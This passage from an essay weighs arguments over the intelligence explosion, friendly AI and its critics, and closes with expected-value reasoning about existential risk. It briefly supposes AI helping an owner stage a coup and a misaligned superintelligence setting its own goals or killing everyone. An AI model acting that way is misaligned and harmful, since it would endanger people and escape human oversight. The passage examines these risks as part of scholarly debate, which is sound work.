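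Whether alignment would solve these problems depends on what alignment means. AI soldiers and officials aligned to an owner would make a coup easier, because they would not disobey. A friendly AI in the older sense would solve that problem by refusing to help, but it would then have to decide which human orders are legitimate, and people would have to agree in advance on how it should decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse are therefore right that good preparation needs politics as well as engineering. But they don't show that preparation is urgent without an intelligence explosion, since their case for urgency rests mostly on the speed of the change.

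### Whether the explosion is worth arguing about

In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote that people were having the wrong argument. He thinks that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen, and slowing AI down won't help much. Halving the pace of progress might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could enforce one. He also doesn't expect alignment research to keep up once the explosion starts, because the superintelligence will be deciding on its own goals.

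Delay is more useful than this implies. Halving the pace of AI development doubles the time left for safety work, and whether that is enough depends on how long the work takes. If researchers need four years and would otherwise have two, halving the pace gives them exactly enough time. It would be useless if they needed fifty years, or if they could learn nothing until the more capable models existed.

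Smith's point about alignment research is a good objection to a plan that relies on that research catching up during the intelligence explosion. It is weaker against the original plan for friendly AI, which was to settle the machine's goals beforehand. A machine that decides on its own goals will presumably judge them by the goals it already has, which makes its initial goals more important. His pessimism may still be justified in practice, since developers can't yet reliably choose what goals a neural network ends up with.

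He also argues that ordinary progress is already fast enough to be as alarming as an intelligence explosion. AI has improved rapidly in mathematics, for instance, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at this rate, AI will be superhuman in most fields fairly soon even without one. A smooth rise in ability could also bring abrupt economic change, because businesses tend to adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and productivity in that industry then rises quickly for a while.

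This argument is the better of the two, but it weakens Smith's case against slowing down. He allows that a slower pace might give alignment research time to catch up if progress is steady. If steady progress is also dangerous, a slowdown is worth considering whether or not an explosion is coming. The possibility of an explosion still affects what to do, because a legislature can respond to a danger that grows over five years but can do almost nothing about one that grows over five weeks unless it has acted in advance.

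### Criticism of the believers

Many critics are less interested in these premises than in why people believe them. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared predictions about intelligent machines with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, a corrupt or limited world soon gives way to a new one, where people have better bodies and no longer die. The resemblance is real, especially in Kurzweil's work, but it is weaker in Yudkowsky's present view, in which the transformation kills everyone, including those who believed in it.

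Horgan criticized the idea more harshly, calling the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Whether self-improvement explodes or fades depends on facts about algorithms. Some people would find the idea of a singularity comforting or exciting either way, so their feelings are very weak evidence about which will happen.

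This reply is correct about the premises. But most people can't check the premises and have to rely partly on who believes them. If an idea would attract followers whether or not it was true, its popularity is weaker evidence for it. So Geraci's comparison gives outsiders a reason to trust enthusiasm less and ask for better arguments, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to ignore the arguments.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported the movement, criticize it on political grounds in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these overlapping movements inherited ideas from eugenics, and that the resulting race to build human-level AI harms people who are already badly off. They prefer smaller systems with a definite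 purpose, which developers can test properly.

That last proposal would be a sensible safety measure even if every founder of the movement had been admirable, and the institute's present leaders, who also want to stop the race, could accept much of it. The movement's history is a fair reason to ask whose interests the founders had in mind when they talked about the future of humanity. But people with bad political ideas can still be right about a machine, so the history can't settle whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

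El Louadi develops the charge of distraction by separating "observable" risks, such as job losses, bias and concentrated power, from "speculative" ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He says that attention to the second group draws money and regulation away from the first. But his evidence for job losses, that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", is also a forecast. If a forecast about jobs can justify action now, a forecast about control of AI can't be dismissed merely for being a forecast, though he can still argue that it is a worse one.

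Researchers can also measure distraction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments in 2025 in which reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less concerned about its immediate harms. That is evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how charities divide their money or legislators spend their time.

El Louadi also thinks the story serves AI companies. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who says public conversation drifts towards science fiction while three or four companies gather enormous power. A warning that a product could end the world also suggests it is very powerful, which may please investors. And if only the largest companies seem able to handle the danger, governments may write rules that suit them.

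A company's self-interest is a good reason to be suspicious of its own account of the danger, particularly when it withholds the evidence, but it is a poor explanation of the whole movement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, which would destroy much of what AI companies hope to sell. Companies can also profit from either exaggerating the danger or playing it down, so we can't tell from their self-interest alone which of their statements to disbelieve.

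### Small chances and enormous stakes

The criticism about priorities is different because it concerns a premise. In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi complained that believers in the singularity say it "could" happen when they have shown only that it isn't logically impossible. Logical possibility is far from enough to justify spending money on the singularity. Suppose a donation has a one in a billion chance of saving 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Multiplying gives ten million lives, so the donation appears to beat one that is certain to save a thousand, and a fundraiser could win any such comparison by assuming more future lives.

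Yudkowsky replied to Horgan that he thinks disaster is probable if people don't solve the problem, so he isn't relying on a small chance. The objection therefore doesn't apply to him, though it does apply to anyone who admits that the chance is minute and then appeals to the size of the future. Whether such a high probability is justified is a separate question, which depends on the premises about goals and takeoff.

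Thorstad found a more surprising problem in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that the risk of extinction in every century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the expected value rises by only *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 1 per cent. People who survive this century face the same risk in every later century, so on average they don't get the enormous future that was supposed to justify the effort.

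The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose this century's risk is 20 per cent, but anyone who survives it will face a risk of only 0.01 per cent in each later century. Survivors can then expect about 10,000 more centuries, so halving the present risk adds about 1,000 centuries on average, instead of half a century. Someone who uses the vast future to argue for friendly AI therefore needs a reason to expect such a drop in risk. A friendly superintelligence that protected everyone would provide one, but only if something very like a singularity happened and went well.

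The case doesn't have to count future generations, though. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1 per cent chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Supporters of friendly AI would then need to show that the risk is around 1 per cent and that their work would reduce it, but not that a singularity would be the most important event in history.
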